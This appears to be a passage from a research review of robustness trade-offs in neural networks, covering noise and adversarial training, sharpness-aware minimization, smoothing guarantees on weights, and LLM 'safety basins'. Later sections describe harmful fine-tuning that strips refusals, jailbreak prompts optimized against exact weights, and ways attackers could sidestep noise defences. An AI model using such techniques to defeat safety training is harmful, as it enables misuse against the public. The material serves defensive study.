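Retraining the adversarially trained network on rotations destroyed its resistance to attack. Kamath and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The loss doesn't prove that the two kinds of robustness are incompatible, since the last two networks have some of each. Adversarial training alone barely changed accuracy on rotated images. The ordinary network already failed under attack, so it had almost no resistance to lose when trained on rotations.

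The evidence is clearer for weaker attacks, where robustness fell step by step as the range of rotations in training grew. Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for artificial data similar to Tramèr and Boneh's. If the strong feature matches the class 60% of the time, a classifier that correctly labels 95% of randomly rotated inputs can correctly label at most 37% of attacked ones.

### When tolerance of noise helps against attacks

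Gaussian noise and small chosen changes are more closely related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. If noise with standard deviation σ carries an image across the wall with probability μ, the distance to the wall is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

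Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 1% becomes −2.33. If σ is 0.1 and noise causes an error 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Noise of this strength typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 5.5, nearly all of it parallel to the wall. The classifier therefore withstands 99% of random changes that are more than 20 times as large as the smallest harmful one, and this gap arises without any special tuning.

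The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distances this formula predicts. Noise training and adversarial training each improved tolerance of both noise and small chosen changes. According to the formula, cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.1% would increase the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used tolerance of noise to guarantee that small changes to an image would not alter a classifier's answer. The classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, one such classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images and provably right on 49% under any change of less than 0.5 in straight-line distance.

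Ford and colleagues also found the losses under fog and contrast changes, which are compatible with these gains. Gaussian noise moves an image a little in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose, so a network that tolerates it needs some margin in all of them. Fog moves the image a long way in a few directions. In Yin and colleagues' noise training, σ was at most 0.1, so the noise in the nine lowest frequencies of a colour channel typically had a length of 0.3 or less (0.1 × √9). Their low-frequency test used changes of length 8 in those same directions. Noise training exposed the network to almost no changes that large in those directions, while making it depend more on the patterns they disrupt.

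Gains against one perturbation therefore tend to carry over to others that move an image in the same directions by similar amounts, and can become losses against those that don't. Training on fog-like noise failed, so matching frequencies is not always enough. Bode's integral holds the total amount of fragility constant in some feedback loops, but nothing here does the same for neural networks, and AutoAugment improved robustness to nearly every disturbance at once.

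### Larger models and broader data

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that larger models and better data reduce failures under everyday alterations, while defences against deliberately chosen changes still protect unevenly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They applied six groups of alterations, including noise, geometric masks and changes of artistic style, and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. The average failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and about 3 for every tenfold increase in data. These effects overlap because larger models also tended to be trained on more data.

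The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, failed 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did no better, and Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of images matters more than their number. But a model can improve on average over the six groups and still get worse on one, and none of the alterations was an attack calculated from the model's own gradients. An older network fine-tuned on images with geometric masks also gained only narrowly, coping with masks of other shapes but not of other colours.

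*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten defended models from a public benchmark against deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. Their accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average when the tests covered several measures of size instead of only the largest single change, and 23.5 points lower under the worst measure. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings also depend on how large the changes are. Varying the permitted straight-line distance moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places. These are uneven gains more than trade-offs, since undefended networks usually fail almost completely under such attacks. The unevenness can also be reduced. *S2O* (2026) reports that controlling the statistics of a network's weights during training, combined with an existing method, gave the best accuracy so far against all three measures at once.

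According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model that withstands replaced words can still be vulnerable to paraphrases or altered characters, and defending it against one class of attacks sometimes makes it more vulnerable to others.

Even a network modelled on an evolved brain can be much more robust to ordinary disturbances than to ones designed to mislead it. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a network wired like a fruit fly's visual system to judge whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. It stayed accurate under flicker, noise and fog, but failed when the researchers optimized the object's surface pattern to mislead it. Similar networks without the fly's detailed wiring were more robust to almost every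 perturbation tested. The results therefore give no evidence that the fly network's tolerance of ordinary disturbances caused its weakness to chosen patterns.

### Heavy training against weight changes

Protecting a network against changes to its weights can also affect how well it tolerates altered inputs. Adversarially trained networks tend to memorize their training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports one network that was right on 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. As a remedy, the paper's method also shifts the weights before each training step, in a direction that raises the loss and by up to a set fraction of their size, so that the network learns to work despite changes to both its inputs and its weights.

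In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found that disturbing a network's weights during training, at the method's standard strength, raised final accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 45% to 55%. They then varied the strength from zero to eight times the standard and found that small disturbances improved the network's best accuracy under attack, but large ones reduced it significantly. Disturbing the weights only for images that the network already handled well raised final accuracy to 58%, so part of the loss in accuracy at standard strength was avoidable.

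Yu and colleagues suggest that a network has limited capacity and must give up some tolerance of altered inputs to withstand large weight changes. Capacity would then be a fixed amount to divide between the two, like the protective resource in Doyle and Carlson's model. But heavy disturbance may instead make the task harder to learn. In the 2020 paper, stopping training early produced the flattest loss along random weight directions, but not the best accuracy under attack, because the network had not yet learned the attacked training images well enough. Repeating Yu and colleagues' experiment with networks of different sizes, and comparing those that fit the training images equally well, would help distinguish the two explanations. If capacity is the constraint, larger networks should lose less tolerance of altered inputs.

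## What tolerance of weight noise guarantees about directed changes

Several training methods make a network tolerate random noise in its weights, some deliberately and others as a side effect. Fine-tuning changes the same weights, but in chosen directions. A theorem shows that any network that tolerates random noise also tolerates directed changes up to some limit. For a large language model, however, that limit is far smaller than the changes developers make in fine-tuning.

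### Training with noise

Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well, but the curvature of the loss can differ greatly between them. These settings are like the level floor of a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Moving along the floor doesn't change the loss, but noise pushes the weights up the walls, which raises the loss most where the walls are steepest. Training with noise therefore tends to move the weights along the floor to where the walls are gentler, much as high mutation rates favoured digital organisms on the flattest fitness peaks.

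The most direct method is to add Gaussian noise on purpose, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) do in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. At each step, the program adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every weight, calculates the slope of the loss there, and applies the correction to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε)

Here θ is the vector of weights, ε the noise, η the step size and ∇L the slope of the loss. The method lowers the average loss of the noisy network, which is about L(θ) + σ²tr(H)/2 near a minimum. It therefore lowers the trace tr(H), and with it the average curvature.

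Ordinary training adds noise without anyone intending it, because it estimates the slope from a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set:

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + ξ)

The sampling error ξ is larger for smaller batches. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a continuous version of this rule, in which the noise grows with the square root of the step size and can vary in strength by direction. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, cite proofs that gradient descent drifts towards a smaller trace when the noise comes from random errors in the training labels. For ordinary batches, they cite an observed correlation between larger batches and sharper minima.

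A large step size limits the largest curvature instead, even without noise. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.01 and λ is 250, the multiplier is −1.5, and the weights overshoot further each time. They settle only where λ is below 2/η, which here is 200. The largest curvature tends to stay near this limit during training, so a larger step size lowers it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use this effect as one way to flatten a language model in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*.

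### Scoring a cloud of copies

Evolution strategies need no slopes. The program makes N noisy copies of the network, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well:

θ ← θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations its score is above the average, and α is the step size. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights.

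*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that evolution strategies (ES) raise the average score of the whole cloud of copies, not the score of the network at its centre. Because the cloud's width is fixed, ES favours weights that tolerate noise of that size. In one of the paper's artificial examples, high scores form a ring around a hole where the score is zero. A wide enough cloud settles with its centre in the hole, since most of the copies then land on the ring.

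They also compared controllers for a simulated walking robot, each with about 167,000 weights and a similar score. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, controllers trained by evolution strategies kept significantly more of their score than those trained by a gradient method or a genetic algorithm. They did not test directed changes. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), however, argues that evolution strategies become equivalent to estimating the slope from small changes as the number of weights grows. If so, they would have little special preference for robust weights in very large networks.

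Recent results with language models also show that scoring noisy copies doesn't always make a network less sensitive to noise. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 noisy copies per step. Early on, many copies did better than the unperturbed model. Later, nearly all of them did worse, yet the model kept improving because differences among the copies' scores still indicated how to change its weights. The same noise hardly changed the average score at the start of training but lowered it substantially by the end. The copies' average score can rise because the unperturbed model improves, even if noise lowers their scores by more than before. For example, if the unperturbed model goes from 40% to 90% and the loss from noise grows from 0 to 10 points, the copies' average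 still rises from 40% to 80%.

### Searching for steep directions

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aims at the worst direction rather than the average one. The program first climbs a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then calculates the slope there and uses it to correct the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/|∇L(θ)|)

This takes two slope calculations per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Wen and colleagues proved that the batch size determines which measure of curvature SAM lowers. If every step uses the whole training set, SAM lowers the largest curvature, because the uphill direction gradually lines up with the most steeply curved one. If every step uses a single example, SAM lowers the trace, because each example has its own steep direction and SAM penalizes them all in turn.

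The choice of place on the valley floor matters when none is best by every measure. Suppose there are three places, each with two steep directions.

| Place | Curvatures | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 1 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 7 and 6 | 13 | 7 |
| C | 12 and 0.5 | 12.5 | 12 |

Gaussian noise and single-example SAM favour A, which has the smallest sum of curvatures, while full-batch SAM favours B, which has the smallest maximum curvature. A program that exactly minimized the loss at the uphill point would favour C, because this minimization lowers the smallest non-zero curvature, as Wen and colleagues show. SAM avoids that outcome only because its gradient calculation leaves out how the uphill point shifts as the weights change.

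Most real training uses batches between these extremes, where the uphill direction need not line up with the steepest curvature, and the proofs do not settle that case. Watts and colleagues use small batches and expect SAM to lower roughly the trace. They warn that this need not lower the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, which is the curvature that determines the damage. Agarwala and Dauphin (2023) found in *SAM operates far from home* that SAM also limits the largest curvatures throughout training, long before the weights are near a minimum. Their theory predicts the largest curvature from the step size and ρ.

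### The smoothing theorem

A low average curvature limits how much a directed change can raise the loss. If the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction, the largest curvature can't exceed the sum of all the curvatures, tr(H). A directed change of length σ therefore raises the loss by at most σ²tr(H)/2, which is the average rise from noise with standard deviation σ in each weight. But with d weights, the noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is much longer than the directed change.

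This calculation holds only while the curvature stays roughly constant. The smoothing theorem needs no such assumption. Cohen and colleagues used it to protect image classifiers against altered inputs, and Chen and colleagues apply it to weights. It concerns any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers safely. Let p be the average score when the weights have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After any change Δ to the weights, the average score under the same noise is at least

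Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |Δ|/σ)

Here |Δ| is the length of the change, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original network, whose weights are centred on θ, with noisy copies of the changed network, whose weights are distributed in the same way around θ + Δ. If Δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap almost completely, so they contain nearly the same networks in nearly the same proportions. A single network can fail abruptly when its weights change slightly, but the average performance over a distribution can't change faster than these proportions do.

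To find the worst case, suppose an adversary chooses which copies fail but must keep the original average at p. Moving the cloud makes the copies furthest along Δ more common, so the adversary does most harm by making those copies fail. A flat boundary across the path then separates success on the near side from failure on the far side. If p is 0.9, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre of the original cloud. Moving the centre a distance |Δ| towards it leaves a gap of 1.28σ − |Δ|, and the formula gives the share of copies still on the safe side. Ford and colleagues assumed a flat boundary for images, whereas here it is the worst possible boundary. Chen and colleagues instead derive the formula from a lemma that Φ⁻¹ of the average score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

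### A model with 7.6 billion weights

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7.6 billion weights, on a set of harmful requests. From many noisy trials, they concluded with 99% confidence that its average safety score was at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003. The theorem then gives these minimum scores:

| Length of directed change | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
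| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.0038 | about 50% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The score is guaranteed to stay above one half only for changes shorter than 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. The noise the model tolerates has a typical length of 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or about 260, which is about 68,000 times as long.

The difference is so large because the noise is spread over billions of directions. It typically moves the weights by only 0.003 in any one direction, so tolerating it shows little about tolerance of longer moves in that direction. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of weights, which only increases the total length of the noise.

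Tolerance of stronger noise would lengthen both distances by the same factor. If the model kept the same score at σ = 0.006, the guarantee would reach 0.0077 and the noise would be about 520 long, so their ratio would not change. A better score under noise would extend the guarantee only slightly. If one noisy answer in a million were unsafe, the guarantee at σ = 0.003 would still reach only 0.014.

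### What the noise-averaged model leaves out

The guarantee covers the average over noisy copies of a network, not the network itself. A fine-tuned network could fail completely while nearly all its noisy copies succeeded, as with the cloud centred on the hole in Lehman and colleagues' example. To benefit from the theorem, the model's owner has to add fresh noise to the weights after fine-tuning. Someone who has a copy of the weights and wants harmful answers can leave the noise out.

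Running many noisy copies for each answer would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues suggest using a single one. They support this with a second theorem, under which a single copy is unlikely to score much below the average if there is a limit on how quickly an individual network's score can change. A score that counts right and wrong answers has no such limit, because it jumps whenever an answer changes. They report that in practice one copy gives results comparable to many.

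Other guarantees apply to the network itself. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) calculate how far the gap between a classifier's scores for two answers can shift if every weight changes by at most ε. For the last layer, the shift is at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. If that sum is 100 and the right answer leads by 1, changing each weight by less than 0.005 cannot reverse the decision. For earlier layers, the limit also includes a factor for each later layer, so it can become very loose in a deep network. They also built a training loss from these limits, which selects directly for tolerance of the worst change rather than of noise.

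### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues also measured the distance between Qwen2.5-7B and several related versions of it.

| Change | Length | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions, small steps | 0.25 | 65 |
| The same, larger steps | 3.14 | 820 |
| From the base model to the instruction-trained one | 26 | 6,800 |
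| The developer's own later version | 152 | 40,000 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | 260 | 68,000 |

All these updates are shorter than the tolerated noise but longer than the guaranteed distance. They are also longer than the 0.01 that Chen and colleagues list as the guaranteed distance, a figure that would require an average score of about 99.96% at this σ. To guarantee a score above one half after an update of length 3.14, the model would have to keep its 90% score at σ = 2.45, more than 800 times the σ in the example.

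Chen and colleagues conclude that making models more tolerant of noise would mitigate harmful fine-tuning. The theorem supports this only for changes much smaller than those caused by the harmful fine-tuning they measured, so for larger changes, their conclusion depends on experiments. They also propose keeping future fine-tuning within the guaranteed distance, and argue that larger models with more tolerance could still learn new tasks within that limit.

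How far fine-tuning moves the weights depends on the method as much as on the task. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method. After the first task, GRPO had moved the weights by 1.00 and evolution strategies by 87. After the fourth, the distances were 1.84 and 173. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies moved the weights about 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues found a ratio of about 1,000 in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026).

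Most of this extra distance comes from a random walk. Hoy and colleagues show that the walk's length after T steps should be about α√(dT/N). With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion weights, N = 30 copies and 100 steps per task, the formula gives 87 after one task and 173 after four, which matches their measurements. Dailey and colleagues estimate that evolution strategies add about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each unit of useful movement in their 7-billion-weight model.

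The length of a weight change alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does. After all four tasks, the weights of the model trained by evolution strategies had moved 94 times as far as those of the GRPO model, but its accuracy on a test of general knowledge had fallen only from 77.5% to 73.8%. The GRPO model's accuracy rose slightly, to 78.3%. The long random walk did some harm, but a directed change of the same length could do far more. Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies eroded earlier abilities.

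### Why the theorem leaves a trade-off open

The theorem guarantees that no directed change shorter than 0.0038 can push the example's noise-averaged score below one half. But it describes only one network at a time, so it can't show a trade-off, which requires a comparison with an ordinary network. Suppose the ordinary network withstands directed changes up to a length of 0.05. The theorem allows a noise-trained network to fail at 0.02, which would be a trade-off, or to last until 1, which would mean that noise training had improved tolerance of both noise and directed changes.

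Both outcomes are also possible in the valley example. Moving from B to A lowers the sum of the curvatures but raises the largest one, while moving to A from a point with curvatures of 20 and 15 lowers the sum and the largest.

### What the four positions predict

If optimization itself creates fragility, as Carlson and Doyle argue, a network trained with weight noise should withstand some directed changes less well than an equally accurate network trained without it. Noise training minimizes the average loss over random weight changes, and a few directions in which the loss rises steeply, among billions, hardly affect that average. The weak points should also depend on the training noise. For example, if the noise affected only half of the layers, the other half should become more fragile. The effect should be strongest in small networks with little spare capacity, because the trade-off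 in Doyle and Carlson's resource model comes from having a fixed amount of resources.

The view that fragility can only be moved predicts, more broadly, that any gain in tolerance of noise comes with an equal loss elsewhere, perhaps in tolerance of directed weight changes or altered inputs. The total fragility that this view holds fixed can't be the sum of the curvatures, because noise training lowers that sum. If a noise-trained network did better against many perturbations and worse against none of those tested, that would be evidence against the view, but it wouldn't refute it, because the loss could be in something untested.

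Newman and colleagues' argument for caution implies that any added fragility comes from optimizing only the average, and that a slightly different goal would remove most of it with little reduction in accuracy. In the valley example, minimizing the average cube of the rise in loss would favour B over A, because cubing penalizes the steepest direction more heavily. But in a network with billions of weights, the rise may hardly vary from one random draw to the next, in which case cubing it would change little. Cautious training would then have to search for the steep directions, as full-batch SAM does.

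If gaps in tolerance appear without any tuning, a network trained without noise should already withstand noise far better than directed changes, and noise training should leave its most sensitive directions largely the same. Noise training could still raise or lower the network's tolerance of directed changes.

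## Experiments on random and directed weight changes

Language models tolerate random weight noise far better than directed changes of the same length. Researchers have measured this gap in models not deliberately trained with noise, so the gap alone is not evidence of a trade-off. In direct comparisons, training methods that made a model more tolerant of noise mostly made it more tolerant of fine-tuning too, with one clear exception.

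### Safety basins

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how well this safety training withstands random changes to a model's weights. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and moved the weights along it step by step. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

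The models refused harmful requests as reliably as before when their weights changed only slightly. Once the weights moved past a certain distance from the originals, the models stopped refusing almost immediately, although they still wrote fluently. Peng and colleagues call the region within this limit a safety basin. Ordinary safety tests don't reveal its size. All four models complied with between 0.2% and 2.5% of harmful requests before their weights were changed, but when noise was added to their weights, Llama 3 stayed safest on average and Vicuna did worst.

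General ability had no such edge in their tests. It was highest at the original weights and declined gradually as the noise grew. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the scoring method. When they marked each answer as right or wrong, they also found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge. When they used the probability that a model gave to a text, performance declined smoothly. A basin is therefore partly a product of the scoring method, since a right answer stays right until noise makes another answer more probable. Noise inside the basin still affects what a model writes. For example, noisy copies of one model all refused the same harmful request but worded their refusals differently.

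Noise in the weights can even protect a model. Attackers sometimes optimize a prompt until it gets past a particular model's refusals. Peng and colleagues found that such prompts succeeded much less often after a slight random change to the weights. These prompts are fragile because they are finely tuned to the model's exact weights. An attacker could respond by optimizing a prompt against several noisy copies of the model at once.

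### The same distance in different directions

Chen and colleagues compared the effects of changing weights in random and worst-case directions in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They made every change the same length so that only the direction differed. They then scored the models on general knowledge, maths, coding and refusing harmful requests.

Most random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score completely unchanged. Based on 100,000 samples, the share of such directions was above 90% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 and above 65% at 0.02, with 99% confidence. The model's coding ability declined at lower noise levels. In one random direction, its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. A model can therefore lose an ability completely at a noise level that leaves its refusals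 intact.

If the average safety score is still at least 0.9 at a noise level of 0.01, the smoothing theorem's guarantee covers weight changes up to about 0.013 in length, instead of 0.0038. Every fine-tuning update Chen and colleagues measured was much longer than that.

The researchers searched for the most harmful direction by starting with a weight change of fixed length and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the loss. At the smallest distance they plotted, all three models had already lost all four abilities. If that distance corresponds to noise of 0.0005, the smallest level in their published scores, the change had a length of about 44 in Qwen2.5-7B. Random noise of that length had no measurable effect. Directed changes were therefore far more harmful than random ones, but the plots don't show how much shorter a harmful change could be.

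Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three updates to Qwen2.5-7B and scaled each to the length of the random noise. The direction towards the developer's own later version was about as harmless as a random one, while the direction of fine-tuning on general instructions was more damaging. In the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which can remove a model's safety training, the model quickly lost its refusals but kept its maths, coding and general knowledge. The result was similar for an update towards writing insecure code, which other researchers had linked to misbehaviour on unrelated questions. The model lost its refusals sooner in this direction than in that of writing secure code, but its general knowledge held up equally well in both.

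Stretching makes the directions comparable, but it also extends them far beyond real fine-tuning. The harmful update was only 0.071 long, so stretching it to a length of 44 multiplies it by about 600. The curves show results along a straight line through the update, which may differ from the results of further fine-tuning.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that the width of a safety basin depends on direction. They defined an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its counterpart without safety training. Llama 2 stayed safe when its weights were moved far in this direction but quickly became unsafe when they were moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

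Yang and colleagues connect the danger to the angle between harmful updates and the alignment direction. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0006, where zero means exactly perpendicular. But random directions were also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0085, as almost any two directions are in a space with so many dimensions. Peng and colleagues found that moderate moves in random directions are harmless, so being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes a change harmful. The measured difference in width is better evidence of the danger than the angle is.

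Yang and colleagues also built a fine-tuning method that penalizes movement away from the alignment direction. It reduced the share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, averaged over training sets in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful, with about the same accuracy on the intended task. Part of the benefit may come from keeping the weights closer to their starting point, regardless of direction.

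Fine-tuning can also make a model less tolerant of random noise. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from the same collection. They then used Peng and colleagues' score to measure the model's average safety under noise.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Average safety under noise | Harmful requests that succeeded without noise |
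|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Chosen at random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

The examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, did the most damage. Many came from tasks that call for very short answers, unlike the long ones the model usually gives. Here a directed change reduced tolerance of both random noise and directed changes. The question about noise training was the reverse, whether training with random noise affects tolerance of directed changes.

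The narrowing might not be visible in the loss. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) mapped the loss of a Llama 3 model around its weights before and after fine-tuning. The curvature pattern differed by only 1.5% for harmful text, compared with 20.4% for general text. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights rather than erasing it.

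### Training for flatter minima

Studies that compare training methods usually measure the damage from fine-tuning as forgetting, which is the increase in loss on the kind of text the model was originally trained on.

Chen and colleagues trained two small language models with 127 million weights for 300,000 steps, one in the ordinary way and one with Gaussian noise of 0.01 added to its weights. They then fine-tuned both on general instructions without adding noise. The ordinary model's loss on the kind of text it was first trained on rose from 2.94 to 3.49, while the noise-trained model's rose from 2.97 to 3.37. The noise-trained model started slightly worse but forgot 27% less, so it was better after fine-tuning. In a similar pair of models, noise training hardly affected how quickly the model learned the new material, so the benefit did not come from learning less.

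Watts and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a broad collection of text. They mainly used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which calculates each training step from nearby weights with a slightly higher loss. In models with 20 to 150 million weights, SAM reduced forgetting by up to 80%. The largest reduction was in a model with 60 million weights fine-tuned on code, whose loss rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They compared models that had learned the new task equally well. SAM still reduced forgetting when the models also had the same loss before fine-tuning, so its advantage didn't come from starting with a less capable model.

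Larger learning rates during pretraining also reduced forgetting, even when they made the original model worse, and so did shortening the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. The ordinary model performed best before fine-tuning when this phase was 20% of training, but it forgot least when the phase was 5%, the shortest tested. Using SAM only in this final phase kept much of its benefit with about a tenth of the extra computation.

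They then took a model with about a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and trained it on 50 billion more, once with SAM and once without. The SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of standard tests and the ordinary version 43.2. After fine-tuning on one maths collection, the SAM version had lost 31% less of its score than the ordinary version. It lost 22% less after fine-tuning on another maths collection and 35% less after fine-tuning on general instructions. The results for music data are unclear, because the paper's conclusion reports no reduction in forgetting there, while an earlier passage describes the SAM version as more robust on all four datasets.

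Models trained with SAM also tolerated Gaussian noise better, although SAM differs from training with such noise. They lost less performance from quantization too, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. When Watts and colleagues stored the weights in four bits each, the billion-weight SAM model lost 40% less of its score. SAM therefore improved tolerance to three kinds of weight change, with only a small loss of initial performance.

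To check whether flatter minima explain the gains, Watts and colleagues measured the curvature in the direction fine-tuning actually took. If Δ is the change in the weights and H the Hessian, this curvature is

κ = ΔᵀHΔ/|Δ|²

and the expected rise in loss is ½κ|Δ|². Among models with 60 million weights fine-tuned on code, κ was lower for those trained with SAM, and it also fell steadily as the learning rate in pretraining increased. The formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, especially after long ordinary training, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

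In these models, tolerance of noise and low curvature in the direction of fine-tuning occurred together. The measurements don't show whether the steepest direction became steeper, because fine-tuning may hardly move the weights in that direction.

### Does noise damage limit fine-tuning damage?

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. They reason that fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, so it should harm existing abilities less than random noise would. But fine-tuning is meant to improve only the new task, and nothing in the procedure protects the old ones. It also moves the weights in directions that sharply reduce the loss on the new examples, and the model's behaviour on other text may change quickly in those directions too.

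Their own measurements contradict the claim when the changes have equal length. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving the weights in the direction of fine-tuning on general instructions did more damage than moving them in random directions. They also trained six versions of the 127-million-weight model for 40,000 steps each. The table shows how much the loss on the original kind of text rose after noise and after fine-tuning. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a typical length of 225, while the fine-tuning updates have a length of only 1.1.

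| Training | Loss undisturbed | Rise under noise | Rise after code | Rise after maths | Rise after web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 0.63 | 1.99 | 1.22 | 1.85 |
| SAM, weak | 3.06 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| SAM, strong | 3.08 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Dropout, weak | 3.06 | 0.19 | 3.99 | 1.19 | 3.67 |
| Dropout, strong | 3.23 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian weight noise | 3.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

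In the ordinary model, fine-tuning did two to three times as much damage as noise 200 times as large. A limit that holds only if the noise is hundreds of times larger than the update has little practical use, since nobody knows in advance how much larger the noise has to be.

Training with Gaussian noise made the model much more robust to both noise and fine-tuning. Noise did about an eighth of the damage it did to the ordinary model, and fine-tuning did between a tenth and a seventh. The ratio between the two kinds of damage therefore stayed roughly the same, much as it would if every curvature were halved. The noise-trained model's starting loss was 0.06 higher, but that difference seems far too small to explain such a large reduction in forgetting.

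Weak dropout produced a trade-off between robustness to weight noise and robustness to fine-tuning. This form of dropout multiplies the signals between a network's layers by random factors during training. The resulting model was almost exactly as good as the ordinary one when undisturbed, and it lost less than a third as much under weight noise. But it forgot about twice as much after fine-tuning on code or web text. After fine-tuning on maths, the two models were about equal when the weights had moved this far, but the dropout model did worse when they moved further.

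HOT predicts this pattern, but the result is isolated. With strong dropout, the model forgot less than the ordinary model in all three cases, but it also performed worse when undisturbed. Chen and colleagues can't explain why dropout and weight noise have such different effects. Repeating the comparison over several training runs would show whether the trade-off is reliable.

Noise tolerance is also an imperfect predictor of which model will forget least. The model trained with strong SAM was three times as sensitive to noise as the model from Gaussian training, but it forgot slightly less in all three cases at this distance. After longer updates, the model from Gaussian training forgot less.

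### What happens when training goes on for longer

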